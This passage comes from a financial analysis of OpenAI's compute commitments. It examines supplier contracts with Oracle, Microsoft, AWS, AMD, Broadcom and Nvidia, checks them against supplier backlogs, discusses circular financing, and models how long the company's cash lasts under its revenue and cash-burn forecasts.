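| Oracle | about $300 billion | 4.5 GW | five years from 2027 | none known |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | not published | not published | about a quarter of the company |
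| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | $138 billion | about 2 GW, plus an earlier contract | eight years for $100 billion of it | 5% to 6% |
| CoreWeave | $22.4 billion | not published | to 2029 | none known |
| Cerebras | over $10 billion | up to 0.75 GW | to 2028 | none known |
| Broadcom | about $350 billion (estimate) | 10 GW | to 2029 | none known |
| AMD | about $90 billion (estimate) | 6 GW | from late 2026 | none known |
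| Nvidia | no price published | at least 10 GW | from late 2026 | $30 billion committed |

Microsoft and Amazon announced their amounts themselves. Tunguz, an investor who tallied the deals in 2025, got the CoreWeave figure by adding three contracts of $11.9 billion, $4 billion and $6.5 billion. The Oracle figure is less well sourced. According to DIGITIMES, the *Wall Street Journal* got it from insiders. Cape Fear Advisors' *Oracle, Adding It Up* describes a search of Oracle's and OpenAI's filings and statements that did not find it.

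AMD and Broadcom announced how many gigawatts of chips OpenAI would take. Outsiders' estimates of the price work out at $15 billion per gigawatt for AMD and $35 billion per gigawatt for Broadcom. That gap is probably too wide to come from chip prices alone, so the two estimates may cover different equipment.

PitchBook's $100 billion entry for Nvidia is the strangest, because it matches the amount Nvidia said in September 2025 that it might invest in OpenAI, not the price of anything OpenAI had agreed to buy.

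Adding chip deals to cloud contracts also counts some equipment twice. Oracle was buying about $40 billion of Nvidia chips for its site in Abilene, Texas, according to IntuitionLabs' *Oracle-OpenAI $300B Deal Explained* (2025), a software vendor's blog post updated in October 2026. OpenAI pays for those chips through its Oracle bill. The four cloud contracts in PitchBook's list, with Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave, total $710 billion on their own.

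### Contracts, options and letters of intent

A take-or-pay contract is the firmest kind of commitment. An option lets OpenAI take more capacity later without obliging it to. A letter of intent or a term sheet records what two companies hope to agree on, and usually doesn't oblige either of them to buy or sell anything.

Headlines tend to give a contract's maximum value. Anthropic's deal with SpaceX is a good example because its cancellation terms are known. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or up to $45 billion in total (Parekh, 2026, *Anthropic’s $517B vs OpenAI’s $750B Compute Race*). But either side can cancel on ninety days' notice, so only about $3.75 billion is committed at any time.

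The terms of OpenAI's deals are mostly secret, but its suppliers' accounts can help check them. A supplier may include a sale in its remaining performance obligation (RPO) only if it has an enforceable contract. Letters of intent don't qualify, nor does extra capacity the customer may choose to buy later. If a supplier's RPO rises by roughly the size of a deal in the quarter the deal was signed, the deal is very likely binding.

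| Supplier and quarter | RPO before | RPO after | Rise | OpenAI deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, to August 2025 | $138 billion | $455 billion | $317 billion | about $300 billion |
| Microsoft, to December 2025 | $392 billion | $625 billion | $233 billion | $250 billion |
| AWS, to December 2025 | about $200 billion | $244 billion | $44 billion | $38 billion |
| AWS, to March 2026 | $244 billion | $364 billion | $120 billion | $100 billion |

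Oracle's figures come from its own reports. Microsoft's earlier figure comes from VectorShift and its later one from Microsoft itself. The AWS series comes from MZ (2026), a newsletter writer who spent nine years at Microsoft, mostly selling its cloud services, and still owns Microsoft shares. The rises don't match the deals exactly because RPO falls as a supplier delivers and grows when other customers sign. Still, four approximate matches are good evidence that the cloud contracts exist and are about as large as advertised. Oracle's match is the best available evidence for its $300 billion contract, since the company does not name the customers in its backlog.

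According to Rallies' *Microsoft's Cloud Backlog Hits $625B With 45% Tied to OpenAI*, OpenAI accounted for about 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion in remaining performance obligations (RPO) in December 2025. That share, about $281 billion, was larger than the new contract, presumably because older contracts were still running.

The next table sorts the agreements from firmest to least firm and gives the latest known position of each.

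| Supplier | What OpenAI signed | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | contracts of a kind CoreWeave normally sells as take-or-pay | still listed at $22.4 billion in April 2026 |
| Microsoft | contract | renegotiated in April 2026, with no visible fall in RPO |
| AWS | contract, with obligations tied to chip performance | enlarged from $38 billion to $138 billion in February 2026 |
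| Oracle | contract, amount unconfirmed | one expansion dropped and a possible delay at another site |
| Cerebras | contract for "up to" 750 megawatts | OpenAI has lent Cerebras $1 billion |
| AMD | agreement for 6 GW, with incentives tied to milestones | first gigawatt due in the second half of 2026 |
| Broadcom | development agreements and a term sheet | first chips due by the end of 2026 |
| Nvidia | letter of intent | Nvidia committed $30 billion for shares instead |

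Microsoft's RPO was $678 billion at the end of June, higher than in December, so the terms it renegotiated in April probably left most of the $250 billion in place, but new contracts with other customers could have offset a cut. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI Is Burning $45 Billion This Year, 80% More Than It Planned*, puts the latest RPO at $677 billion and notes that Microsoft has not disclosed OpenAI's share.

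Oracle and OpenAI dropped a planned 600-megawatt expansion at Abilene in March 2026. In September, Oracle issued a force majeure notice, a warning that events outside its control might excuse a delay, for a New Mexico campus that was waiting for power. IntuitionLabs reports that Oracle maintained the project was on schedule. Neither episode cancelled the main contract.

### What became of Nvidia's $100 billion

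Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent in September 2025. OpenAI would deploy at least 10 GW of Nvidia systems, and Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as each gigawatt came into use. The plan was the clearest case of circular financing among these deals because Nvidia's investment would grow with the number of its chips OpenAI installed.

Nvidia and OpenAI never turned their original investment plan into a final agreement. Nvidia instead committed $30 billion to the 2026 funding round, less than a third of the original maximum. OpenAI still uses Nvidia chips on a very large scale, but mostly rents them from Oracle, Microsoft and other companies that buy them from Nvidia.

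The episode is a reason to be cautious about the Broadcom figure, which is the largest in PitchBook's list and also rests on a term sheet and an outsider's estimate of the price. OpenAI seems to be going ahead with the chip, since Ehsan lists it among the reasons for the company's overspending in 2026, but that is little evidence that OpenAI will ever buy all 10 GW.

### Is OpenAI's total a contract or a forecast?

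It is also unclear whether OpenAI's own total is a sum of contracts or a spending forecast. The Information's review of OpenAI's financial statements put purchase commitments at roughly $665 billion on 31 March 2026, covering Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and projects including Stargate. That is close to the $688 billion total of the announced contracts with those three companies, so it looks like a sum of contracts. But Parekh gives the same $665 billion as OpenAI's earlier forecast of its spending on compute through 2030. The two would match only by coincidence, so somebody has probably relabelled one as the other.

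The newer figure of $750 billion has the same problem. Ehsan calls it compute commitments and Parekh calls it a forecast. Ehsan also reports that some existing OpenAI investors questioned the company's "nonbinding spending commitments", which suggests that at least part of the total is only a plan.

### Binding contracts can still shrink

PitchBook argues that OpenAI's obligations "do not flex downward", while its revenue can. That may be legally right, but MZ describes large cloud contracts as working rather differently in practice. A customer promises to spend a large total in exchange for discounts, pays as it uses the service, and may owe the difference at the end if it has used less than it promised. The supplier can invoice that shortfall, but according to MZ both sides expect to use it as a bargaining chip in the next contract, because neither wants to lose the relationship.

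Microsoft also began to warn, in its filing for the December 2025 quarter, that estimating its remaining performance obligations (RPO) involves judging the "potential renegotiation of commitments". The $250 billion contract entered its books that quarter, which makes OpenAI the obvious reason for the new wording, though it could be routine caution by lawyers. The share of RPO that Microsoft expected to turn into revenue within a year also fell, from 40% to 25%, which is easy to explain because most of the revenue from a very long contract comes after the first year.

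MZ also argues that the AWS contracts are heavily back-loaded, with most of the spending near the end. The argument uses the average remaining life that Amazon publishes for its contracts, which rose from 4.0 to 6.4 years between June 2025 and June 2026:

1. Multiplying the RPO by its average life gives 780 for June 2025 ($195 billion × 4.0) and about 3,174 for June 2026 ($496 billion × 6.4).
2. The difference, 2,394, belongs to the $301 billion of new contracts.
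3. Dividing one by the other gives the new contracts an average life of almost eight years.
4. A ten-year contract used at a steady rate has an average life of only five, so customers must expect to use most of the capacity late.

The last step holds only if Amazon's figure measures when the revenue will arrive. If it measures how long each contract has left to run, then an eight-year contract with OpenAI and a ten-year one with Anthropic would produce a figure of about eight or nine years even if the payments weren't back-loaded. MZ's experience as a salesman is better evidence than the calculation. Much of the capacity doesn't exist yet, so OpenAI can't be paying for it now.

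### Who builds, owns and borrows

Oracle is the clearest case of how the arrangement works:

1. A developer builds the site. At Abilene this is Crusoe, which raised $15 billion to expand from two buildings to eight.
2. Oracle leases the buildings for many years and fills them with chips, paying for those largely with borrowed money.
3. When a hall is ready, Oracle sells OpenAI the use of it.
4. OpenAI pays over the life of the contract, and Oracle uses the money to pay its landlord, its electricity bill and its lenders.

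So the developer and Oracle pay for construction years before OpenAI has paid for it. Oracle (2026) reported capital spending of $55.7 billion in the year to May 2026, while its operations generated $32.0 billion of cash. Its borrowings rose from $92.6 billion to $129.5 billion. OpenAI, by contrast, had no debt at the end of March 2026, according to The Information's review. It owed less than $750 million under leases and had spent $46 million on buildings and equipment in the quarter.

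This also explains how OpenAI can have hundreds of billions of dollars of commitments that barely appear on its balance sheet. A customer records the cost of a service as it receives the service, but must record a liability for a leased asset once it gets the use of it. It can be hard to tell whether a compute contract is a service or a lease. Cape Fear Advisors points out that CoreWeave's auditor, Deloitte, listed this question among the hardest judgements in its audit. If accountants treated OpenAI's contracts as leases, its balance sheet would show far larger liabilities, although its payments would be the same.

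Oracle had delivered little of the contract by May 2026. American companies must disclose any customer that provides 10% or more of their revenue, and Oracle disclosed none for the year to May. OpenAI therefore paid it less than $6.7 billion that year. At the reported size of the contract, the annual bill will eventually be about nine times that amount.

Critics saw the difficulty as soon as the contract became public. Fortune (2025) quotes Ophir Gottlieb, the head of a market research firm, who asked how Oracle could buy the chips and take on more debt for a customer with $10 billion of revenue. Oracle has since changed its terms. Most of the AI contracts it signed between December 2025 and May 2026 require customers to pay for the chips in advance or supply their own, according to its fourth-quarter results. Oracle signed with OpenAI before this change, so it probably still has to finance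 OpenAI's chips itself.

On 20 November 2026 Oracle announced that it had secured all the funding it needed to fulfil the OpenAI contract, including vendor financing (credit from its own suppliers). It said its Abilene site was nearly complete and that it expected to receive Nvidia's newest chips at its next site, in Shackelford County, Texas, within weeks. Oracle made the announcement after selling $20 billion of debt and shares, and denied in advance any media reports to the contrary (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). Oracle can now probably afford to build what it promised, but its funding doesn't show whether OpenAI can afford to rent it.

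### What a gigawatt costs to rent

OpenAI has earned about $10 billion a year for each gigawatt it uses. The contracts give a rough idea of what it will pay.

| Agreement | Annual payment | Capacity | Rent per GW a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, as reported in September 2025 | $60 billion | 4.5 GW | $13.3 billion |
| Oracle, as arranged earlier in 2025 | $30 billion | 4.5 GW | $6.7 billion |
| AWS, the February 2026 enlargement | $12.5 billion | about 2 GW | $6.3 billion |

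One of the two Oracle figures is twice the other for the same capacity. Oracle told investors in June 2025 that one contract would bring in more than $30 billion a year from its 2028 financial year, which starts in June 2027. IntuitionLabs treats the $300 billion deal as a later agreement that doubled the annual payment. OpenAI would earn more per gigawatt than it pays in rent at the lower price, and less at the higher one.

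The higher price is more plausible for a five-year contract in which Oracle buys the chips. A data centre costs around $50 billion per gigawatt, including chips, and five years at $6.7 billion would bring in only $33 billion. AWS can charge less because its contract is longer and uses Trainium, Amazon's own chip. The AWS average may also include early years in which OpenAI uses much less than 2 GW.

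If OpenAI pays $13.3 billion, each gigawatt from Oracle will add to its losses unless it earns at least a third more from a gigawatt than it did in 2025. That is possible, since newer chips do more work with the same electricity. But prices per token are falling, and part of the capacity will go to training, which brings in no revenue directly.

### What Oracle would be left with

Suppose 4.5 GW of data centers costs $225 billion to build, and OpenAI pays Oracle $60 billion a year for five years, or $300 billion in total. That leaves $75 billion for electricity, staff, interest and profit. If OpenAI stopped paying after two years, Oracle would have collected $120 billion. Oracle and its landlords would still have to recover $105 billion of building costs, with chips that were already two years old.

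Oracle warns shareholders of this in its annual report, without naming OpenAI. If a key customer couldn't pay, Oracle could be "locked into multi-year commitments for excess data center space". Its leases typically last for a different period from its customers' contracts, so Oracle could lose money even if a customer paid in full and then left. Oracle could sue OpenAI for what it was owed, but Microsoft, Amazon and the other suppliers would be making claims against OpenAI at the same time.

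Oracle's main protection is that another customer may want the capacity. Its managers claim they can move capacity between customers within hours, according to Rallies' *Oracle's $300B OpenAI Deal and $523B RPO Expose Future AI Oversupply Risk*. In September 2026 Oracle (2026) reported that demand was still outgrowing supply and that it had signed more than $30 billion of new AI contracts in three months. If OpenAI failed because of its own mistakes, Anthropic or another rival might well take over its data halls at a good price.

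The protection would be weakest when Oracle needed it most. OpenAI is most likely to run out of money if customers everywhere spend less on AI or investors stop funding AI companies, and in either case its rivals would be cutting back too. Rallies cites a Goldman Sachs warning that data-centre occupancy would peak in late 2026. Oracle's September results don't yet show a glut, but they reflect demand from before OpenAI's sales stalled.

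### Money that returns to the supplier

On 27 February 2026 Amazon announced in a single press release that it would invest $50 billion in OpenAI and that OpenAI would expand its AWS contract by $100 billion over eight years. Amazon had paid the whole $50 billion by the end of July, but OpenAI has yet to spend most of the $100 billion.

If OpenAI spends all of Amazon's $50 billion investment on AWS, Amazon gets its cash back, minus the cost of running the data centres. It also keeps its OpenAI shares and reports $50 billion of revenue. In effect, it has paid for the shares with computing capacity. This is not fraud, because Amazon delivers the capacity and can lose money on the shares. But the revenue is poor evidence that an independent customer thought the capacity was worth $50 billion.

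Amazon's investment is loosely linked to OpenAI's purchases from Amazon. It covers half of the spending added when the contract was enlarged, or four years of it at the average rate, and OpenAI can spend the cash on Oracle's bills or its own staff instead. OpenAI had also signed the original $38 billion contract months before Amazon invested. But the investment and the commercial relationship were never fully separate, because Amazon's duty to make the later payments would have ended if the companies had ended their collaboration agreement.

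Microsoft booked $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, and at the end of that year OpenAI still owed it $6.0 billion, MZ notes from Microsoft's annual report. That is about three months of bills. An unpaid balance this large works like an interest-free loan from Microsoft to OpenAI, though it may simply reflect the payment terms the companies agreed.

AMD gave OpenAI warrants to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each, whereas Amazon bought shares in OpenAI. OpenAI earns the warrants in stages, as it buys more chips and as AMD's share price reaches certain targets, the last of which is $600. At that price the warrants would be worth $96 billion, slightly more than the estimated $90 billion cost of the chips.

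The warrants are therefore closer to a discount than an investment. AMD's other shareholders bear the cost, because each new share reduces their portion of the company. AMD also has to subtract the value of the warrants from the revenue it reports, whereas Amazon has no such deduction because it received OpenAI shares in return for its money. The warrants are also weak evidence that OpenAI isn't obliged to buy the full 6 GW, because AMD would have less reason to reward each purchase if OpenAI already had to make them all.

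OpenAI lent its chip supplier Cerebras $1 billion in January 2026 to help it start deploying the capacity, according to The Energy Mag. A customer makes such a loan when it badly wants a product that the supplier can't afford to make. The loan seems unlikely to inflate demand for OpenAI's own services.

### Do these deals inflate demand?

Critics of circular financing argue that suppliers are paying for their own sales. A supplier's investment lets OpenAI place a larger order, which raises the supplier's reported growth and share price and so helps it invest more. Other companies see the orders and build more data centres. If final customers never pay enough to cover the cost, all this spending depends on new investment.

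Suppliers appear to fund part of OpenAI's spending. Amazon and Nvidia promised $80 billion of the March round, about two-thirds of it, not counting Microsoft's share. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI received $10 billion from customers and had costs of $20.9 billion, excluding pay in shares. If suppliers funded two-thirds of the $10.9 billion shortfall, they covered about a third of those costs. This is a rough estimate, because OpenAI could also draw on money it had raised earlier from SoftBank and others.

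MZ estimates OpenAI's share of the growth in Microsoft's cloud revenue in the year to June 2026 at 20% to 46%, depending on how cloud revenue is measured and what OpenAI paid the year before. A widely quoted figure of 69%, for the 2025 growth of Microsoft's Intelligent Cloud division, which includes Azure, is too high. MZ found that it came from dividing OpenAI's whole 2025 bill, $17.2 billion, by the division's $24.8 billion of growth, as if OpenAI had paid Microsoft nothing in 2024.

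OpenAI's total costs in 2024 were $12.48 billion, according to its audited accounts. If half of that went to Microsoft, as in 2025, its Microsoft bill grew by about $11 billion, or 44% of the division's growth. So the critics' number is much too high, but OpenAI's importance to Microsoft is probably near the top of MZ's range.

Defenders of the deals reply that the capacity is real and that OpenAI uses it. Oracle delivered 850 megawatts of computing capacity to its customers in the three months to August 2026, and its cloud infrastructure revenue more than doubled from a year earlier. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra at Abilene, and the model raised OpenAI's sales considerably. Neither Oracle, which has the largest contract, nor CoreWeave holds a known stake in OpenAI. This is the defenders' best point, because it shows that OpenAI also signs enormous contracts with suppliers that haven't invested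 in it.

But full data centres don't settle the argument, because the critics' claim is about who pays, and OpenAI will keep its chips busy as long as it has money. Researchers can always find more experiments to run, and free users always have more questions.

Several kinds of evidence would do more to separate them:

- **Who pays for the compute.** If demand is sound, customers' payments should cover a growing share of OpenAI's computing bill. They covered about 48% of its adjusted costs in the third quarter of 2026, up from 40% in the second, but sales then stalled.
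- **The price of spare capacity.** When OpenAI gives up a site, another tenant that received no money from the supplier should take it at a similar rent.
- **Unpaid bills.** If the amount OpenAI owes Microsoft grows faster than its purchases, Microsoft is lending it more of the money to buy with.
- **Purchases after the investments stop.** OpenAI should keep buying from Amazon and Nvidia at the same rate without new money from them.

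Oracle's accounts will provide an early test of whether OpenAI is buying as much as reported. If the contract starts in 2027 on the reported scale, OpenAI's payments should soon exceed 10% of Oracle's revenue, and Oracle will have to disclose how much its largest customer is paying.

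## Forecasts of the computing bill, and how far $122 billion goes

OpenAI's contracts show roughly what it has agreed to buy from each supplier. Its forecasts give a single total for the computing bill, along with expected revenue and cash burn. Five such totals became public between November 2025 and September 2026.

| Date of figure | Total | Period | What it covers | Average per year | First carried by |
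|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $1.4 trillion | eight years | commitments for data centres and chips | $175 billion | OpenAI |
| February 2026 | about $600 billion | to 2030 | compute | $120 billion | CNBC |
| February 2026 | $665 billion | to 2030 | training and running models | $133 billion | The Information |
| July 2026 | about $750 billion | to 2030 | computing power | $150 billion | *Wall Street Journal* |
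| July 2026 | about $856 billion | 2026 to 2030 | compute and infrastructure | $171 billion | *Financial Times*, in September |

The averages assume that each period to 2030 lasts five years. They make the drop from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion look much smaller, because the first total covers three more years than the second. *OpenAI won't make money by 2030* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that the bank HSBC estimated $792 billion of the $1.4 trillion would fall due before the end of 2030, and the rest by 2033. On that basis, OpenAI cut its plan by about a quarter in February, from $792 billion to $600 billion, and by July had raised it to slightly more than $792 billion.

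That comparison holds only if the totals measure the same thing, and the first may not. *OpenAI Plans $600 Billion Spend on Compute through 2030* (Babu and Rooprai, 2026) reports that Altman had said the $1.4 trillion would develop 30 GW of capacity. That is about $47 billion per gigawatt, close to the usual cost of building and equipping a data centre. So the $1.4 trillion may be the cost of construction, which suppliers mostly pay initially, while the later totals look more like what OpenAI expects to pay for computing.

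The two February figures came out within days of each other. *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030* (Ghaffary, 2026) describes the $600 billion as what OpenAI was telling investors it planned to spend. The Information took the $665 billion from OpenAI's financial forecasts. The company may have given investors a round target that was lower than its own detailed forecast. The Information's report also helps answer the older question of whether the $665 billion is a forecast or a sum of signed contracts, because the figure was clearly a forecast in February, several weeks before the date of the accounts that supposedly list it as purchase commitments.

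The rise to $750 billion comes from new cloud agreements, according to the *Journal* report summarised in OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s Planned Cloud Spending Hits $750 Billion as Computing Efforts Ramp Up* (2026). The largest known agreement is with Amazon, for an extra $100 billion over eight years. If spread evenly, about $60 billion of that would fall before 2031, so other deals must account for much of the increase. The *Journal* also reported that cloud spending had caused tension between Altman and Friar.

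The gap between $750 billion and $856 billion more likely reflects different definitions, since both figures date from July. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, points out that the $856 billion covers infrastructure as well as computing power. That could include sites that OpenAI develops itself. OpenAI announced the first of these on 22 July, according to Semafor's *OpenAI to spend more on data centers* (2026). OpenAI had also prepared the presentation with the $856 billion figure for a computing deal, so it had some reason to look like a very large customer.

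### The revenue forecasts

OpenAI has raised its revenue forecasts along with its spending plans.

| Forecast made | Revenue in 2026 | Revenue in 2027 | Revenue in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | $30 billion | about $62 billion | over $280 billion |
| July 2026 | about $36 billion | not reported | $350 billion |
| Late 2026 | $35 billion | about $105 billion | not reported |

According to The Decoder, OpenAI's February forecast for 2030 included revenue of about $150 billion from consumers, $70 billion from ChatGPT for companies, $47.5 billion from the API, and $15 billion from hardware and other new products, for a total of $282.5 billion. Sales of ChatGPT to companies would be 35 times their 2025 level of $2 billion. OpenAI also expected to have 2.75 billion weekly users by 2030, more than twice as many as in December 2026.

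OpenAI's revenue would have to grow 78% a year to go from $35 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. It has grown faster than that so far, rising 3.5-fold in 2025, and should rise about 2.7-fold in 2026. OpenAI's short-term forecasts have also been reliable. Revenue beat the 2025 forecast by $100 million, and 2026 revenue is coming in about 16% above the February forecast.

The forecast for 2027 looks much harder to meet. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI has told investors to expect about $105 billion, three times the 2026 figure. If the run rate is still $50 billion at the end of December, it would have to grow by about 12% every month of 2027, to about $190 billion, to meet the forecast. If it had reached $70 billion by December, as OpenAI forecast in October, it would only have to double to about $150 billion.

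It is unclear whether OpenAI made the 2027 forecast before or after its sales stalled. The 2026 forecast seems to allow for the stall, because it matches what OpenAI would earn if sales stayed flat until the end of December. If OpenAI produced both forecasts together, it expects sales to recover very quickly.

### The forecasts of cash burn

The Decoder gives three of OpenAI's year-by-year forecasts, taken from The Information's reporting. The table also includes the December 2026 figures in the last column, and the bottom row totals each complete forecast. A minus sign means OpenAI burns cash.

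| $ billion | Early 2025 | Autumn 2025 | February 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | −8 | −17 | −25 | −45 |
| 2027 | −20 | −35 | −57 | −40 |
| 2028 | −11 | −47 | −85 | – |
| 2029 | +12 | −8 | −51 | – |
| 2030 | +41 | +38 | +39 | – |
| **2026 to 2030** | **+14** | **−69** | **−179** | – |

In early 2025 OpenAI expected to generate $14 billion in cash over these five years. A year later it expected to burn $179 billion. Although the forecasts for the earlier years got much worse, each version has OpenAI generating roughly $40 billion in cash in 2030. The 2030 recovery therefore looks more like a fixed goal than a result of the calculation.

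The Information first reported the December figures in *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), citing people familiar with the company's finances. The $45 billion is 80% above the $25 billion that OpenAI had forecast in February. OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter, so the forecast leaves more than $41 billion for the other three. Ehsan lists the causes as infrastructure, a custom chip called Jalapeno, a consumer device and tougher competition. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元*, names computing contracts and hardware as the main causes.

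OpenAI now expects to burn $85 billion in 2026 and 2027 together, only $3 billion more than it planned in February. But the new forecast for 2027 depends on $43 billion more revenue than the old one. In November 2025 Fortune reported that OpenAI expected to burn 57% of its revenue in each of the two years. The figure for 2026 is now 129%, and OpenAI forecasts 38% for 2027.

OpenAI's revenue plus its cash burn roughly equals the cash it pays out, which by this measure will be $80 billion in 2026 and $145 billion in 2027. If sales only doubled in 2027, to $70 billion, and OpenAI still spent what it had planned, it would burn $75 billion that year instead of $40 billion.

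Stan, relaying the *Financial Times*, reports that OpenAI projected in May that it would burn about $305 billion from 2026 to 2030, and lowered that to $278 billion in the July presentation. Stan objects to alarmed coverage of the $278 billion because it was $27 billion lower than the May estimate. But the yearly forecasts from February add up to only $179 billion, so the expected burn rose by about $126 billion in three months before it fell in July.

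### How the bill can rise while the burn falls

Cash burn is all of a firm's costs, including its computing bill, minus what customers pay, so the bill can rise while burn falls. If a firm plans to spend $100 on compute and $20 on everything else, and expects $90 from customers, it will burn $30. If it then raises its compute plan to $140 and its sales forecast to $135, the computing bill rises 40% but the burn falls to $25.

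Stan gives a different explanation, which is that partners finance much of the construction. Suppose the extra $40 is the price of a data centre that a partner builds near the end of the period. The firm may count all $40 in its infrastructure plan but pay only $8 of rent before the period ends. The other payments come later, so they don't appear in the burn forecast. OpenAI can also lower the burn for a while by paying for computing with credits or paying its bills late.

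The July figures allow a rough test of how much these delayed payments matter. If revenue grows at a steady rate from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, it will total about $760 billion. With another $278 billion from investors, OpenAI would have about $1,038 billion. Paying the full $856 billion for compute and infrastructure would leave about $182 billion, or $36 billion a year, for staff, marketing and everything else. OpenAI spent roughly $17 billion on those things in 2025, some of it in shares, so $36 billion a year is believable for a company that expects to grow so much.

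The forecasts can therefore add up even if OpenAI pays the entire bill itself by 2030. It may still draw on partner finance, particularly if Microsoft keeps taking a large share of revenue, because that would use up much of the $182 billion. But customers would have to supply nearly three-quarters of the money, and almost half of the five-year revenue would come in 2030 alone.

Forecasts of OpenAI's computing bill and its cash burn both rose between February and July. The bill rose by between $191 billion and $256 billion, depending on which February total is used, and the burn rose by about $99 billion. Higher revenue forecasts probably account for most of the difference. The claim that the bill rose while the burn fell uses the change in the bill since February and the change in burn since May, because no May figure for compute is public.

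### How far $122 billion goes

The March round looks very small beside the spending totals and a good deal larger beside the burn.

| Compared with | Amount | $122 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments over eight years, November 2025 | $1,400 billion | 9% |
| Compute to 2030, February 2026 | $600 billion | 20% |
| Computing power to 2030, July 2026 | $750 billion | 16% |
| Compute and infrastructure to 2030, July 2026 | $856 billion | 14% |
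| Cash burn 2026 to 2030, February forecast | $179 billion | 68% |
| Cash burn 2026 to 2030, May forecast | $305 billion | 40% |
| Cash burn 2026 to 2030, July forecast | $278 billion | 44% |

The burn is the better comparison, because investors have to cover only what customers don't pay. The calculation below also counts the $25 billion of cash in OpenAI's leaked accounts for the end of 2025, and assumes that investors pay the whole $122 billion.

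1. The opening cash and the round come to $147 billion.
2. OpenAI burns $45 billion in 2026, which leaves $102 billion.
3. It burns $40 billion in 2027, which leaves $62 billion.
4. If the July forecast of $278 billion still holds for the whole period, OpenAI has $193 billion left to burn from 2028 to 2030, or about $64 billion a year.
5. At that rate the $62 billion runs out around the end of 2028.
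6. By the end of 2030 OpenAI will have burned $278 billion against $147 billion of funding, so it still has to raise $131 billion.

So the round pays for nearly three years from January 2026, and OpenAI would need to raise slightly more than another $122 billion to reach the end of 2030. It would have to raise money well before the end of 2028, since it can't safely let its cash fall to zero.

The fourth step affects the date most. OpenAI's earlier forecasts had its cash burn peaking in 2028 and its cash flow turning positive in 2030. If it still expects to generate $39 billion in 2030, it must expect to burn $232 billion across 2028 and 2029, or $116 billion a year. The money would then run out in July 2028. OpenAI would need another $170 billion by the end of 2029, though it could recover $39 billion of that in 2030. The net burn through 2030 would be the same, but investors would have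 to provide more money, and sooner.

With the higher opening balance of $40 billion that The Decoder reports, OpenAI could last until early 2029 at the even rate, but it would still have to raise $116 billion. If investors had paid only the $80 billion that filings and company announcements confirm, OpenAI would have $20 billion left at the end of 2027.

### If revenue is lower

A 20% cut would reduce the 2030 revenue forecast from $350 billion to $280 billion. This isn't an especially gloomy assumption, because OpenAI was forecasting about $280 billion in February. The gap between its planned and actual run rate in November was also 20%.

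Losing $70 billion of revenue in 2030 would raise the amount OpenAI still needs from $131 billion to $201 billion, if its costs stayed the same. But revenue is unlikely to match the forecast through 2029 and then fall a fifth short in 2030. If revenue grew at a steady rate from $105 billion in 2027 to $280 billion in 2030, OpenAI would take in $114 billion less over the three years than if it grew steadily to $350 billion. The table includes this case and two others. All three assume that costs stay the same and that the later burn, before any lost revenue, is spread evenly over the years.

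| Case | Cash at the end of 2027 | Money runs out | Still to raise by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's forecasts | $62 billion | end of 2028 | $131 billion |
| Revenue falls behind after 2027 and is 20% lower in 2030 | $62 billion | autumn 2028 | $245 billion |
| Revenue 20% lower every year from 2027 | $41 billion | mid-2028 | $300 billion |
| Burn in 2027 is 80% above forecast, as in 2026 | $30 billion | mid-2028 | $163 billion |

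If revenue falls 20% short of the forecast, OpenAI has to raise roughly twice as much, but its money runs out only a few months sooner. This is because most of the lost revenue would have come in 2029 and 2030, after the March money was gone. The round therefore protects OpenAI fairly well against weak revenue in 2027, but hardly at all by 2030.

Flat sales would be far more serious. If OpenAI took in $50 billion in 2027 and still paid out $145 billion, it would burn $95 billion and start 2028 with only $7 billion. It would surely cut spending before then, so this case mainly shows how much the plan relies on growth resuming soon.

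How much OpenAI could cut depends on its contracts. Under a take-or-pay contract it would save nothing, because it would have to pay for the computing whether or not it used it. Otherwise, fewer sales would normally mean less inference. OpenAI expects gross margins between 52% and 67%, down from an earlier goal of 70% by 2029. At a 60% margin, it would save 40 cents of direct cost for each dollar of lost sales, and the $245 billion in the table would fall to about $200 billion.

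OpenAI could also train less. Training accounts for nearly $440 billion of the $665 billion in the February forecast, including $32 billion in 2026 and about $65 billion in 2027, and inference accounts for the other $225 billion or so. Two-thirds of the bill therefore doesn't depend directly on how many customers OpenAI has, and in principle the company can choose how much of it to spend. But cancelling a training run on chips it has already reserved wouldn't save money unless it could sell the capacity or use it to serve paying customers. OpenAI would probably also lose revenue if its models fell behind.

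### The $130 billion on the balance sheet

A source familiar with OpenAI's finances told Forlini in early December that the company had $130 billion on its balance sheet. The calculation above suggests less. OpenAI would have started with $147 billion and burned about $40 billion by the end of November, which leaves $107 billion. Several things could explain the missing $23 billion:

- The opening cash may have been $40 billion instead of $25 billion, which would add $15 billion.
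- OpenAI has since secured $11 billion of a new funding round, according to Ehsan. Any part of that already paid would count too.
- The source may have been describing an earlier date. OpenAI received SoftBank's last $10 billion on 1 October, when it had burned less of the year's $45 billion.
- "On its balance sheet" may not mean cash. It could include investments that OpenAI can't sell quickly, or even all of its assets.

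The first two would be enough by themselves. The $130 billion is also consistent with 杨 and Ehsan, who both report more than $100 billion in cash. 杨 dates that figure to the end of September.

That earlier figure helps show when Nvidia and Microsoft paid. By 30 September, Amazon and SoftBank had together paid $70 billion. Even with $40 billion of opening cash, OpenAI would have had $110 billion before any cash burn. It burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter and spending then sped up, so it had probably burned well over $10 billion by September. To have more than $100 billion left, it must have received some of the $42 billion due from Nvidia, Microsoft and the smaller investors, unless it raised cash elsewhere.

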